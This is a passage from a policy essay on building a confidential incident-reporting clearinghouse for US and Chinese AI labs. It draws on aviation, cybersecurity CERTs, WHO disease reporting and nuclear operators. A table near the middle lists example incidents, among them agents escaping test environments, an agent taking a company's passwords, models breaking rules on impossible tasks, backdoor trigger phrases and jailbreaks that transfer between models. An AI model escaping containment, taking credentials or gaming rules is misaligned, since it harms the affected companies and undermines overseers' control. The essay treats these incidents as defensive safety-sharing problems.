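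NASA's system needs a single regulator that can promise not to punish. Pilots feared penalties from the FAA, and the FAA could waive them. No single office can do that for labs in two countries. A promise from the US government would not protect a Chinese lab from the Chinese government, or protect either country's labs from bad publicity and lost customers.

A clearinghouse could add to its few possible sources by letting individual engineers report mistakes, as pilots do. The leading labs employ thousands of engineers, who could describe mistakes that managers had missed or preferred not to discuss. This would protect the engineer's identity better than the lab's, since details in the report might still show which lab it came from. A lab that found out about the report might treat it as a leak of trade secrets.

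NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation, and China has one too. Both belong to an international group in which the operators of such systems compare what they learn. AI labs could start the same way, with a separate system in each country. Each government would then have to promise immunity only to its own people, and the systems would share lessons without sending names abroad. The hard part would be finding a Chinese counterpart to NASA that knows enough about AI to understand the reports and is independent enough of the regulator for labs to trust it.

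## What does cybersecurity show about sharing warnings between rivals?

The United States and China each have a national computer emergency response team (CERT) for cybersecurity, but no equivalent for AI. Teams from both countries have belonged to the same international association for more than twenty years, and their contacts have continued despite repeated accusations of hacking. These contacts have worked less well when sanctions applied or when a warning concerned a software flaw that nobody had fixed yet.

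### How CERTs pass on a warning

In August 2011 a Gmail user in Iran complained online about an odd alert in the Chrome browser. Someone was impersonating Google with a false certificate, a digital document meant to prove that a website is genuine. According to *Global Incident Response* (Droz 2022), Germany's national CERT noticed the post, traced the certificate to a Dutch company called DigiNotar, and alerted the Dutch government's CERT. The Dutch CERT contacted DigiNotar and Google, and Google informed Microsoft and Mozilla. Investigators then discovered that hackers had broken into DigiNotar's entire system, which also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Microsoft agreed to delay a security update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace the government's certificates.

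The German and Dutch teams helped each other although no contract obliged them to. Droz, a veteran of Swiss incident response, credits personal relationships built before the crisis. But nobody contacted the Iranians, who were the main victims, because most Western security teams would have risked legal trouble under US sanctions.

The largest association of such teams is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990 after an early computer worm. Its members include national CERTs and the security teams of companies and universities. Monash University's *FIRST Membership* reports more than 695 members in 105 countries.

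A team that wants to join FIRST needs existing members to sponsor it, and one of the sponsors has to visit its offices. *FIRST Site Visit Documents Overview* (Ruefle, Rajnovic et al., 2020) says the visit should establish whether the team would protect the information it received. Since August 2023, FIRST has required a written report of the visit with every application. An AI clearinghouse could require such visits too, although American and Chinese labs are unlikely to let each other inspect their security. A security team from a third country would be a more acceptable visitor.

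Vetting alone does not create trust. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) draws on interviews and surveys with staff from twelve national teams, including Russia's but not America's or China's. It reports that some teams avoid countries whose foreign policy conflicts with their own, or share information only in exchange for something. Cooperation also suffers when people who know each other change jobs, which could be a serious problem for AI labs because they often hire one another's staff.

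### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard maintained by FIRST, to mark messages with a colour that shows how far recipients may pass them on. The current version dates from August 2022, according to the *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the American government's civilian cyber agency. That version renamed the white label "clear" and added a stricter form of amber.

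| Label | Who may see the message | AI report that might carry it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Details of a suspected theft of model weights |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | A weakness in test environments that labs are still closing |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | A fault that a lab's business customers have to fix |
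| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not through public channels | A lesson for outside safety testers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A finding that is safe to publish |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender of a message chooses its label and can add other restrictions. Anyone who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows needs the sender's explicit permission. In a clearinghouse, staff would have to relay these requests, because the recipient would not know whom to ask.

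A large AI lab has millions of customers, and it could legitimately share a message marked plain amber with any of them who needed it for protection. Amber-strict would be the safer default.

The labels are a professional convention. A team that ignores them may lose its colleagues' trust and stop receiving warnings, which is a serious loss for a CERT but a minor one for an intelligence service. The labels also don't override a law that requires the recipient to inform its government.

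### The Chinese and American teams

China's national team, CNCERT/CC, was founded in August 2001. Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit technical centre that coordinates the country's response to cyber incidents. In practice, it answers to the CAC, which also regulates AI. CNCERT/CC also runs one of China's national databases of software flaws. Its American counterpart was US-CERT, founded in 2003, but CISA has since absorbed that team's work.

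The two teams have cooperated on routine cases even when relations were bad. In June 2013, CNCERT/CC's director said the team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of the year and had promptly handled most of them. He also said China had "mountains of data" on American attacks. In December 2024, CNCERT/CC accused the United States of hacking two Chinese technology organizations to steal trade secrets.

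These accusations make it harder to treat a national CERT as a neutral technical office. Under a voluntary UN norm, states should not attack one another's CERTs or use their own for attacks. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* notes that the teams have still come under growing political pressure. Droz thinks Britain made a mistake by placing its national team within an intelligence service, because foreign colleagues then wondered why they should talk to it. If an AI clearinghouse relied on national nodes, foreign participants would have the same doubts about each node's parent agency.

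### When sanctions reached FIRST

FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019. The Chinese company had been a member since 2010, but in May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organizations. FIRST had to comply because it is an American non-profit corporation. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that FIRST acted on legal advice after a further change to the export rules and publicly regretted the outcome. Huawei lost access to an automated system for sharing information about malware and to specialist groups where members discussed threats.

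In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022), part of the Russian antivirus company, protested that this undermined the trust the profession depends on. CovertAction Magazine, which is partisan and hostile to US foreign policy, names other suspended teams, including those of Russia's central bank and several security firms. Droz defended the principle of keeping such teams connected, comparing incident response to medical supplies, which countries do not normally sanction.

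It is hard to tell what has changed since then. The European directory TF-CSIRT, in a record last updated in November 2025, shows that Huawei has not been a FIRST member since 2 September 2019. Yet in July 2026, Ransomware.live's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* (2026) listed Huawei and gave FIRST as its source. The same list includes Hikvision and Dahua, two camera makers that have been on the Entity List since October 2019. Either FIRST has found a lawful way to work with restricted companies, or the website copied old data. An export licence would be one way for a listed company to return, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licences to listed companies from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. FIRST does not appear to have announced the return of the Russian and Belarusian teams.

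CNCERT/CC, Alibaba and Tencent Cloud also appear on the July 2026 list, and none seems to have lost its membership. FIRST therefore suspended a particular company when a legal restriction applied to it, rather than expelling China's teams over the rivalry with the United States. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI clearinghouse, but Huawei is one of the ten Chinese companies that might join one. The clearinghouse's founders would need written permission from the US government to exchange safety information with restricted companies, preferably before the first emergency.

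### Official contact between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. China suspended it in May 2014, when US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and it never resumed.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets, or knowingly support such hacking, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Each side also promised to answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and they planned regular ministerial talks and a hotline for problems with those requests.

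Ministers held three rounds of talks by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced them with a law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue, which met in October 2017. Neither government appears to have announced another session since, or published an example of a case resolved through the hotline. Neither has formally withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, but it is hard to find signs that either still uses it.

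It is also uncertain whether the agreement reduced hacking. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the American indictments or a reorganization of China's military may have contributed more to it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

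The newest official channel includes many other countries. According to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), a UN expert group first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013, and the UN launched a global directory of them on 9 May 2024. By then 92 states had named a contact. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) puts the number above 120 by October 2025.

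UN staff test the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to reply within 24 hours. In March 2025 they ran the first simulated incident. Some states have objected to adding live information sharing or a way to settle disputes, and to using the directory to judge other governments' behaviour. The directory therefore helps a government find the right official but does not oblige that official to explain anything.

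The directory now belongs to a permanent UN process that began its substantive work in July 2026. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by the Russian association NAIIS, reports that Russia pressed for improvements to the directory. In a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu's delegate said that confidence comes from knowing what will happen when someone uses a channel, not from adding more channels. For now, it is also unclear what will happen when someone uses the direct US–China channel for AI incidents.

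### Microsoft's early notices and the SharePoint attacks

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security companies technical details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. The companies use the time to prepare filters that block attacks while customers install the updates. Members have included at least a dozen Chinese firms.

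In July 2025, hackers attacked hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The timing of the attacks raised suspicion that someone had leaked an early notice about the flaws.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | A Vietnamese researcher demonstrates the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Microsoft receives the details |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft notifies members of its programme, according to an employee of Trend Micro, the company behind the contest |
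| 7 July | Hackers make the earliest attempts that Microsoft later finds |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases fixes, which turn out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | Hackers who have found a way around the fixes begin mass attacks |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency updates |
| 22 July | Microsoft blames three groups based in China, two of them linked to the state |

The attacks are well documented, and Microsoft's attribution is strong evidence that groups in China took part, although Beijing denied involvement. The leak, however, is only suspected. The first attempts came a day before Microsoft released the fixes, so the hackers could not have learned of the flaws by studying them. They might have got the information from a member of the programme, found the flaws themselves, or obtained details of the Berlin demonstration. ProPublica reported that Microsoft employed engineers in China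 to maintain the affected software, which is another possible source. Microsoft said it would review the episode, but it does not appear to have published any finding that a member was responsible.

In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, from its programme for sharing software vulnerabilities with security firms. Attack code from the programme had appeared online, and DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement.

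In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had limited the notices it sends to member companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These companies no longer receive working code that demonstrates a flaw. They get a written description at the same time as the public, when Microsoft releases the fix. Innocent Chinese security firms therefore have less time to protect their customers, many of whom use the same Microsoft products as Americans.

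A clearinghouse with twelve labs would be smaller than Microsoft's programme, but the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients and notices. If each lab independently had a 1% chance of leaking any given notice, the chance of at least one lab leaking it would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Over ten notices, the chance of at least one leak would be about 70%. The 1% figure is invented, and real leaks would not be independent, but a clearinghouse still should not routinely send attack instructions, even to mostly trustworthy members.

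### China's reporting rules and Log4j

The Chinese law behind Microsoft's restriction took effect on 1 September 2021. Companies that make software or network equipment must report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organizations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product.

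The ministry shares the reports with CNCERT/CC and the police. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in a 2023 Atlantic Council study that the reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of unknown flaws. Both conclusions are plausible, but no public evidence appears to link any particular mandatory report to a particular attack.

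The best-known test of the rules came within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free tool for recording what software does, and it is built into an enormous number of programs. Anyone who could get a vulnerable program to record a certain line of text could take control of the program. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the Chinese ministry said it had learned of the flaw that same day from another organization.

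Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform. According to Droz, the government complained that the company should have told it before telling Apache. Alibaba Cloud said it had not recognized at first how serious the flaw was.

As written, the two-day deadline did not apply to Alibaba Cloud as the finder of the flaw, because it had not made Log4j. The rules encourage but do not require finders to report to the ministry, and they allow finders to tell the product's maker abroad. Some lawyers might argue that Alibaba had a duty to report because its own products contained Log4j. Either way, the penalty showed Chinese companies that the government might expect more than the written rules require. A Chinese lab would therefore probably consult the ministry before sending a flaw to an international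 clearinghouse, even if its lawyers thought it could go ahead.

It is also uncertain how the first attackers learned about the Log4j flaw. The internet company Cloudflare found an attack from 1 December, a week after Alibaba's report and eight days before the flaw became public. An insider may have leaked it, or a skilled reader could have worked it out from the proposed fix that Apache's developers posted on a public website at the end of November.

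Chinese companies also have reason not to trust the American government with unfixed flaws. The US National Security Agency kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years so that it could exploit it. Someone stole the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to disable computers around the world, including many in China. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. It has no general rule like China's requiring companies to report their own unfixed flaws to the government, but a Chinese lab may see little practical difference once a report reaches Washington.

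### Which AI warnings could be used as weapons

A warning about a software flaw is useful to attackers as well as defenders until a fix is in place. The same is true of some AI reports but hardly true of others.

| Report | Could a recipient use it to attack? | Who should get the details first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped through an unfixed flaw in a server program | Yes, until users install a fix | The program's maker |
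| A prompt defeats a model's safeguards | Yes, and it may work on other companies' models | Developers of the affected models |
| A secret phrase triggers harmful behaviour in an open-weight model | Yes, possibly for as long as people run the model | The developer and major users |
| An agent obtained a company's passwords | Yes, until the company cancels them | That company |
| Agents reached the internet because staff misconfigured a test | Only if the report names a system that is still exposed | All labs |
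| Models are more likely to break rules when a task is impossible | Hardly | All labs, or the public |

Prompts that defeat safeguards, often called jailbreaks, are harder to handle than ordinary software flaws. Researchers have found that some jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on another's. If an American lab sent Chinese labs a working jailbreak so that they could protect their models, those labs could also use it against the American lab's model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter within days. The maker of an open-weight model cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded, so it may never become safe to share the details.

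One precaution, used in Microsoft's new arrangement, is to describe the problem but withhold the working attack. This protects less than it used to, because AI models have become good at writing attack code and may need only a short description. Until the most dangerous flaws are fixed, a clearinghouse should tell only those who can repair them.

Many of the most useful AI warnings need no attack details. In the Artifactory case, OpenAI could have sent other labs the general lesson at once and withheld the details of the flaw until JFrog had fixed it.

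Splitting a report in this way would also reduce the conflict with Chinese law. A notice that advises labs to search their logs for messages between agents describes no software flaw, so a Chinese lab that received it would have nothing to report to the ministry within two days. A Chinese lab could probably also send such a notice abroad without breaking the ban on sharing unpublished flaws, although it would be wise to confirm this with the ministry first. If a Chinese lab received a notice, searched its own products and found a flaw, it would have to report that flaw within two days.

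## What does disease reporting show about states that fear the cost of a warning?

The Chinese government penalized Alibaba Cloud for reporting the Log4j flaw abroad first. In public health, the government has to send the warning, and the penalty comes from other countries, which stop flights and refuse goods. The rules on such warnings changed after China hid much of the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, and COVID-19 has been their hardest test.

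### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement that covers nearly every country. Each country has a focal point, an office that exchanges messages with the WHO at any hour, much as a national node would with a clearinghouse. The UK government's protocol for its focal point lists four diseases that a country must always report: smallpox, polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes.

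| Question in Annex 2 | Wuhan on 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes, because several of the 27 known patients were severely ill |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, because nobody had identified the cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Uncertain, because doctors had not confirmed that patients infected one another |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably, given what had happened during SARS |

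The last question is an odd one, since the losses that tempt a government to stay silent also count as a reason to report.

Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They then have 24 hours from the assessment to notify the WHO, according to the amended text reproduced by the Council of the EU. A country can therefore take three days without missing a deadline, and it decides for itself when its assessment is finished.

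The WHO may use news reports, tips from doctors or messages from other governments without waiting for an official notification, but before acting it must ask the country concerned to verify them. The country has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other governments what it has heard. The WHO gives official notifications more protection. It passes them to other governments in confidence and normally keeps them from the public unless the disease is already spreading abroad or the WHO has declared an emergency.

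That declaration, of a "public health emergency of international concern", was the WHO's highest level of alert until September 2025, when amendments took effect that added a higher one, the pandemic emergency. The director-general makes the declaration after consulting a committee of experts, and the affected country may present its case to the committee. Governments still decide for themselves whether to close their borders.

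### SARS, 2002–03

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | The first known patient falls ill in Foshan, in Guangdong province |
| Late November | A Canadian system that scans the world's news picks up reports of an unusual flu outbreak in Guangdong |
| 10 February 2003 | The WHO's Beijing office receives an email about a strange disease in Guangdong, and ProMED, a mailing list for outbreak reports, carries a question about it |
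| 11 February | China reports 305 cases and five deaths to the WHO |
| 21 February | An infected doctor from Guangdong checks into a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests catch the disease and carry it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada |
| 12 March | The WHO issues a global alert |
| 2 April | The WHO advises travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong |
| 8 April | *Time* magazine publishes an accusation by Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, that officials are hiding cases in Beijing |
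| 20 April | China raises Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339 and dismisses the health minister and the city's mayor |
| 5 July | The WHO declares the outbreak contained |

SARS killed 774 people by the WHO's count. China first reported the outbreak to the WHO 87 days after the first known patient fell ill, and one day after the WHO had heard about it from another source. China's second disclosure, in April, also followed an unofficial one.

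China had broken no treaty duty by keeping quiet. The regulations at the time required countries to report only three diseases (cholera, plague and yellow fever) and gave the WHO no clear right to act on an email from a stranger. WHO member states, including China, agreed to the present rules in May 2005, after an epidemic persuaded them to let an international body use unofficial sources against them.

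### COVID-19, from December 2019

Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that the WHO set up to review the world's response. The 27 December entry comes from China's official white paper, which *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarizes.

| Date | Event |
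|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a puzzling pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 27 December | A hospital reports several unexplained cases to a district disease control centre |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to the city's hospitals |
| 31 December | A Chinese business site reports on one notice, and the WHO learns of the outbreak by three routes |
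| 3 January 2020 | The WHO formally asks for verification, and China gives it details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts say on national television that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend an emergency, and Wuhan locks down |
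| 30 January | The WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |

The WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December, and none was a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's health authorities saw the news and wrote to the WHO for more information. ProMED posted a machine translation of a Chinese news article, and the WHO's scanning system picked up the post. Later that day Wuhan published a bulletin about 27 cases, and the WHO's office in China noticed it.

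The new rules seem to have saved time. The first group of confirmed patients began entering hospital on 16 December, so the WHO had official case details within 18 days, compared with 87 for SARS. (The SARS count starts from an illness rather than a hospital admission, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.) But the early messages contained little information about whether people were infecting one another, which was the most important question. The Independent Panel found that by the end of December there were signs that they probably were. The WHO kept reporting until 19 January that it lacked definitive evidence of human-to-human transmission, although it warned that it was possible.

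The Independent Panel concluded that the regulations slow action more than they help it. It judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and that the WHO could have advised governments to assume the virus spread between people until shown otherwise. It also blamed governments elsewhere, most of which did little in February despite the alarm. Its interim report criticised Beijing more sharply. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* quotes its judgement that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures "more forcefully" that January.

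Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, rejected the charge of slowness in January 2021, saying that China had been the first country to raise the alarm and had acted decisively on incomplete information. The white paper makes a similar case, citing reports to local authorities from 27 December 2019 and the genome that the National Health Commission shared with the WHO on 12 January 2020. Under the terms of the regulations, China was perhaps only a few days late, depending on when its assessment counts as finished. Its delay in saying that the virus spread between people is much harder to defend.

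### The first genome and the laboratory that released it

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, nine days before anyone published it. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to release findings about the virus without permission. Two days later Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence and submitted it to GenBank, a public archive run by the US government. With Zhang's consent, his colleague Edward Holmes in Sydney posted the sequence on a website for virologists on 11 January. Laboratories abroad could then start designing tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus.

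The next day, Shanghai's health authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", the South China Morning Post later reported. The official handover to the WHO took place the same day. In April 2024 Zhang slept outside another laboratory in protest after its managers told his team to leave, saying the building needed renovation for safety reasons. He was later allowed back. Nobody has proved that the 2024 dispute was connected with the genome, but any Chinese researcher thinking of sending a warning abroad without permission will have noticed both episodes.

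GenBank may have missed an even earlier chance. Documents that a US congressional committee published in January 2024 show that Lili Ren, a scientist in Beijing, submitted a nearly identical sequence on 28 December 2019. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer, and deleted the entry from their queue on 16 January without publishing it. They followed ordinary procedure and had no reason to think the file was urgent. A clearinghouse could make the same mistake if it checked whether a report was complete before anyone read what it said.

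### What a warning costs

Under the regulations, countries should avoid travel and trade restrictions that go beyond the health risk. On 30 January 2020, the WHO's committee recommended no travel or trade restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed some, according to figures in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Many of these restrictions may have been sensible, but health ministers will remember them when deciding whether to report the next outbreak.

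South Africa suffered more directly for reporting. Its scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 25 November 2021, and Britain suspended flights from the region the same day. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at sequencing. The variant was already in several other countries, which had looked less carefully for new variants.

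Suppose a government loses *L* if it reports an outbreak. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the outbreak with probability *p*, and the government then loses *L* plus a further amount *D*, because the disease has spread and nobody trusts the government. Silence has the lower expected loss when *p*(*L* + *D*) is less than *L*, which is the same as *p* being below *L*/(*L* + *D*). If *D* equals *L*, reporting is the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 50%. If *D* is three times *L*, that threshold falls to 25%.

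Systems such as ProMED raise *p*. They don't have to uncover everything, and they don't have to be very accurate, since the WHO checks with the government afterwards. The WHO has long said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. The WHO can do less about *L*, which depends on other governments.

The calculation assumes that the government knows about the outbreak. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's willingness to report from its capacity to detect an outbreak and pass the news up to the national level. Outside sources can help with both. In a large country, local officials who fear their superiors may be the first to conceal an outbreak. A news report can then inform the national government as well as the World Health Organization.

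### Samples in return for vaccines

Countries also have to share samples of the virus itself, and they fear getting nothing in return. Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a WHO network, which uses them to choose the strains for each season's vaccines. In 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. Its health minister objected that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

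The dispute led to two arrangements. The first is a framework that the WHO's members agreed on in 2011, under which companies that use the network help pay for it and promise to provide some of their products in a pandemic. The second is GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008. According to EncycloReader, the Indonesian minister considered its mechanism "fair and transparent", and Indonesia was one of the first countries to share data through it.

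GenBank lets anyone download a sequence anonymously, but GISAID requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and share the data only with people who have accepted its terms. Contributors evidently like these terms. GISAID held 17.6 million coronavirus sequences by the end of January 2026, and it calculates that the average country shares 90% of its sequences only there (GISAID, 2026).

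Holding so much of the world's data gives GISAID's managers a lot of power. An investigation reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2023) describes GISAID as an association registered in Munich that does not have to publish accounts and whose advisory groups rarely meet. In October 2025 GISAID stopped sending regular updates to several services that track new variants, including Nextstrain, the most widely used.

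GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives its reasons. GISAID says one service had published a tool that let anonymous users fetch data on more than 17 million viruses, and another scientist had shared login details, which would be serious breaches of the terms. Its weaker complaint against Nextstrain was that few people still downloaded the regional data packages Nextstrain produced. Bedford and Neher (2026) reply for Nextstrain in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that the packages were only ever a by-product of the project. Nextstrain's analyses of GISAID data have been frozen since 1 October 2025. GISAID says it offered to keep producing the family trees of the virus that Nextstrain needed, and that Nextstrain never followed up.

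One developer appealed to GISAID's own compliance board, which upheld the decision. Think Global Health argues that governments cannot build a pandemic system around an unaccountable private body that can cut off access at will. The same argument applies to a clearinghouse, so it should specify in its terms when it may suspend a lab, and someone outside the organization should hear any appeal.

The WHO's members tried to settle the exchange of samples for benefits in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO to distribute during a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share. But the agreement leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries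 cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

WHO member states missed their first deadline for the PABS annex, in May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

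AI labs could have the same grievance as Indonesia. If a Chinese lab described a failure in detail and an American competitor used the description to build a better safeguard, the Chinese lab would want that safeguard. A clearinghouse could require members to share any fix they develop from a notice. This rule would be easier to agree on than vaccine quotas because copying a fix costs almost nothing, though labs might object if the fix revealed how their models work.

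### After the American withdrawal

On 18 July 2025 the United States formally rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said the amendments expanded the WHO's authority and did too little about its susceptibility to political influence and censorship, "most notably from China". Officials also claimed the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. Experts called this untrue in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025).

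The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In a joint statement, Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy accused it of obstructing "the timely and accurate sharing of critical information" during the pandemic. The record supports only part of this accusation, because the WHO alerted every government two days after China gave it the first case details, although it was too cautious about saying that the virus spread between people.

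It is less clear how much information has stopped flowing. American officials no longer take part in the WHO's committees and technical groups, according to HHS. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* cites the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which said the country would also leave the influenza network. Yet The New American's *States Join WHO Network; CDC-WHO Cooperation Continues Despite U.S. Withdrawal* reports that the influenza division of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still appears to send data to the network. The magazine is hostile to the WHO and presents this as a scandal, so it has a motive to exaggerate. It also points out that the United States remains a party to the 2005 regulations and so must still report dangerous outbreaks within the deadlines.

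If the magazine is right, flu experts have kept up a useful exchange after their government renounced the organization that runs it, much as the American and Chinese CERTs went on handling each other's routine cases. But vaccine makers need new flu data every year, and a clearinghouse would take a long time to become that essential.

### Who would notice an AI accident from outside?

Outbreaks give themselves away because patients travel and doctors talk. Some AI accidents would also leave traces that outsiders could find:

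- A company whose systems an agent attacks has its own logs, as Hugging Face did.
- Cloud providers and software registries may see odd traffic or malicious packages before anyone knows which lab is responsible.
- Independent researchers can test any open-weight model, wherever its developer is.
- Employees may speak up, as Jiang did in Beijing, though they would need protection that he and Zhang lacked.

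A clearinghouse could collect such signals and ask every lab about them, as in the imagined Hugging Face notice of 14 July. If a lab did not answer, the clearinghouse could follow the WHO's procedure and send out a notice anyway, based on the outside evidence. A lab that wrongly denied involvement would have to explain itself later, which would make silence riskier.

However, outside sources would seldom reveal a near miss, because the evidence is in the lab's own logs. If outsiders had only a 2% chance of discovering one, a lab would expect to lose less by hiding it unless the penalty for hiding were more than 49 times what it would lose by reporting, and no voluntary body could impose a penalty that large.

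For those events, a clearinghouse would have to make reporting less harmful to the lab, which it can do more easily than the WHO can for a country. An outbreak warning must usually include the location to be useful, so the country cannot avoid the travel bans. Other labs can learn from a badly sealed test environment without knowing whose it was. Suppose that removing the lab's name cut the harm from reporting to a tenth, and that being found to have concealed an event still did twice as much harm as a named report. A 5% chance of discovery would then be enough to make reporting worthwhile, instead of 50%.

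## What do nuclear operators and anti-piracy reporting show?

For more than thirty years, American, Russian and Chinese power companies have shared reports of mishaps at their nuclear plants through a private association that keeps the reports confidential. The American and Chinese governments both belong to a centre in Singapore that collects reports of piracy and sends out alerts. Both bodies mainly exchange information among members that include rivals, and neither regulates anyone, so they are closer to a clearinghouse than ICAO or the WHO is.

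### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which binds both the United States and China. After an accident, a government must immediately tell the countries it could affect what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. This duty applies only if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another country, so the convention does not require a government to report a cooling pump failure if staff restart the pump in time.

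Plant operators set up their own way to share reports of smaller events. On 15 May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. According to WANO's *Safety is everyone's business*, Chernobyl had convinced operators that an event at one plant affected every plant. None of Italy's reactors was of the Soviet design, for example, but its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that many of WANO's programmes followed those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American industry had set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Today WANO has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors.

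### How operators learn from one another

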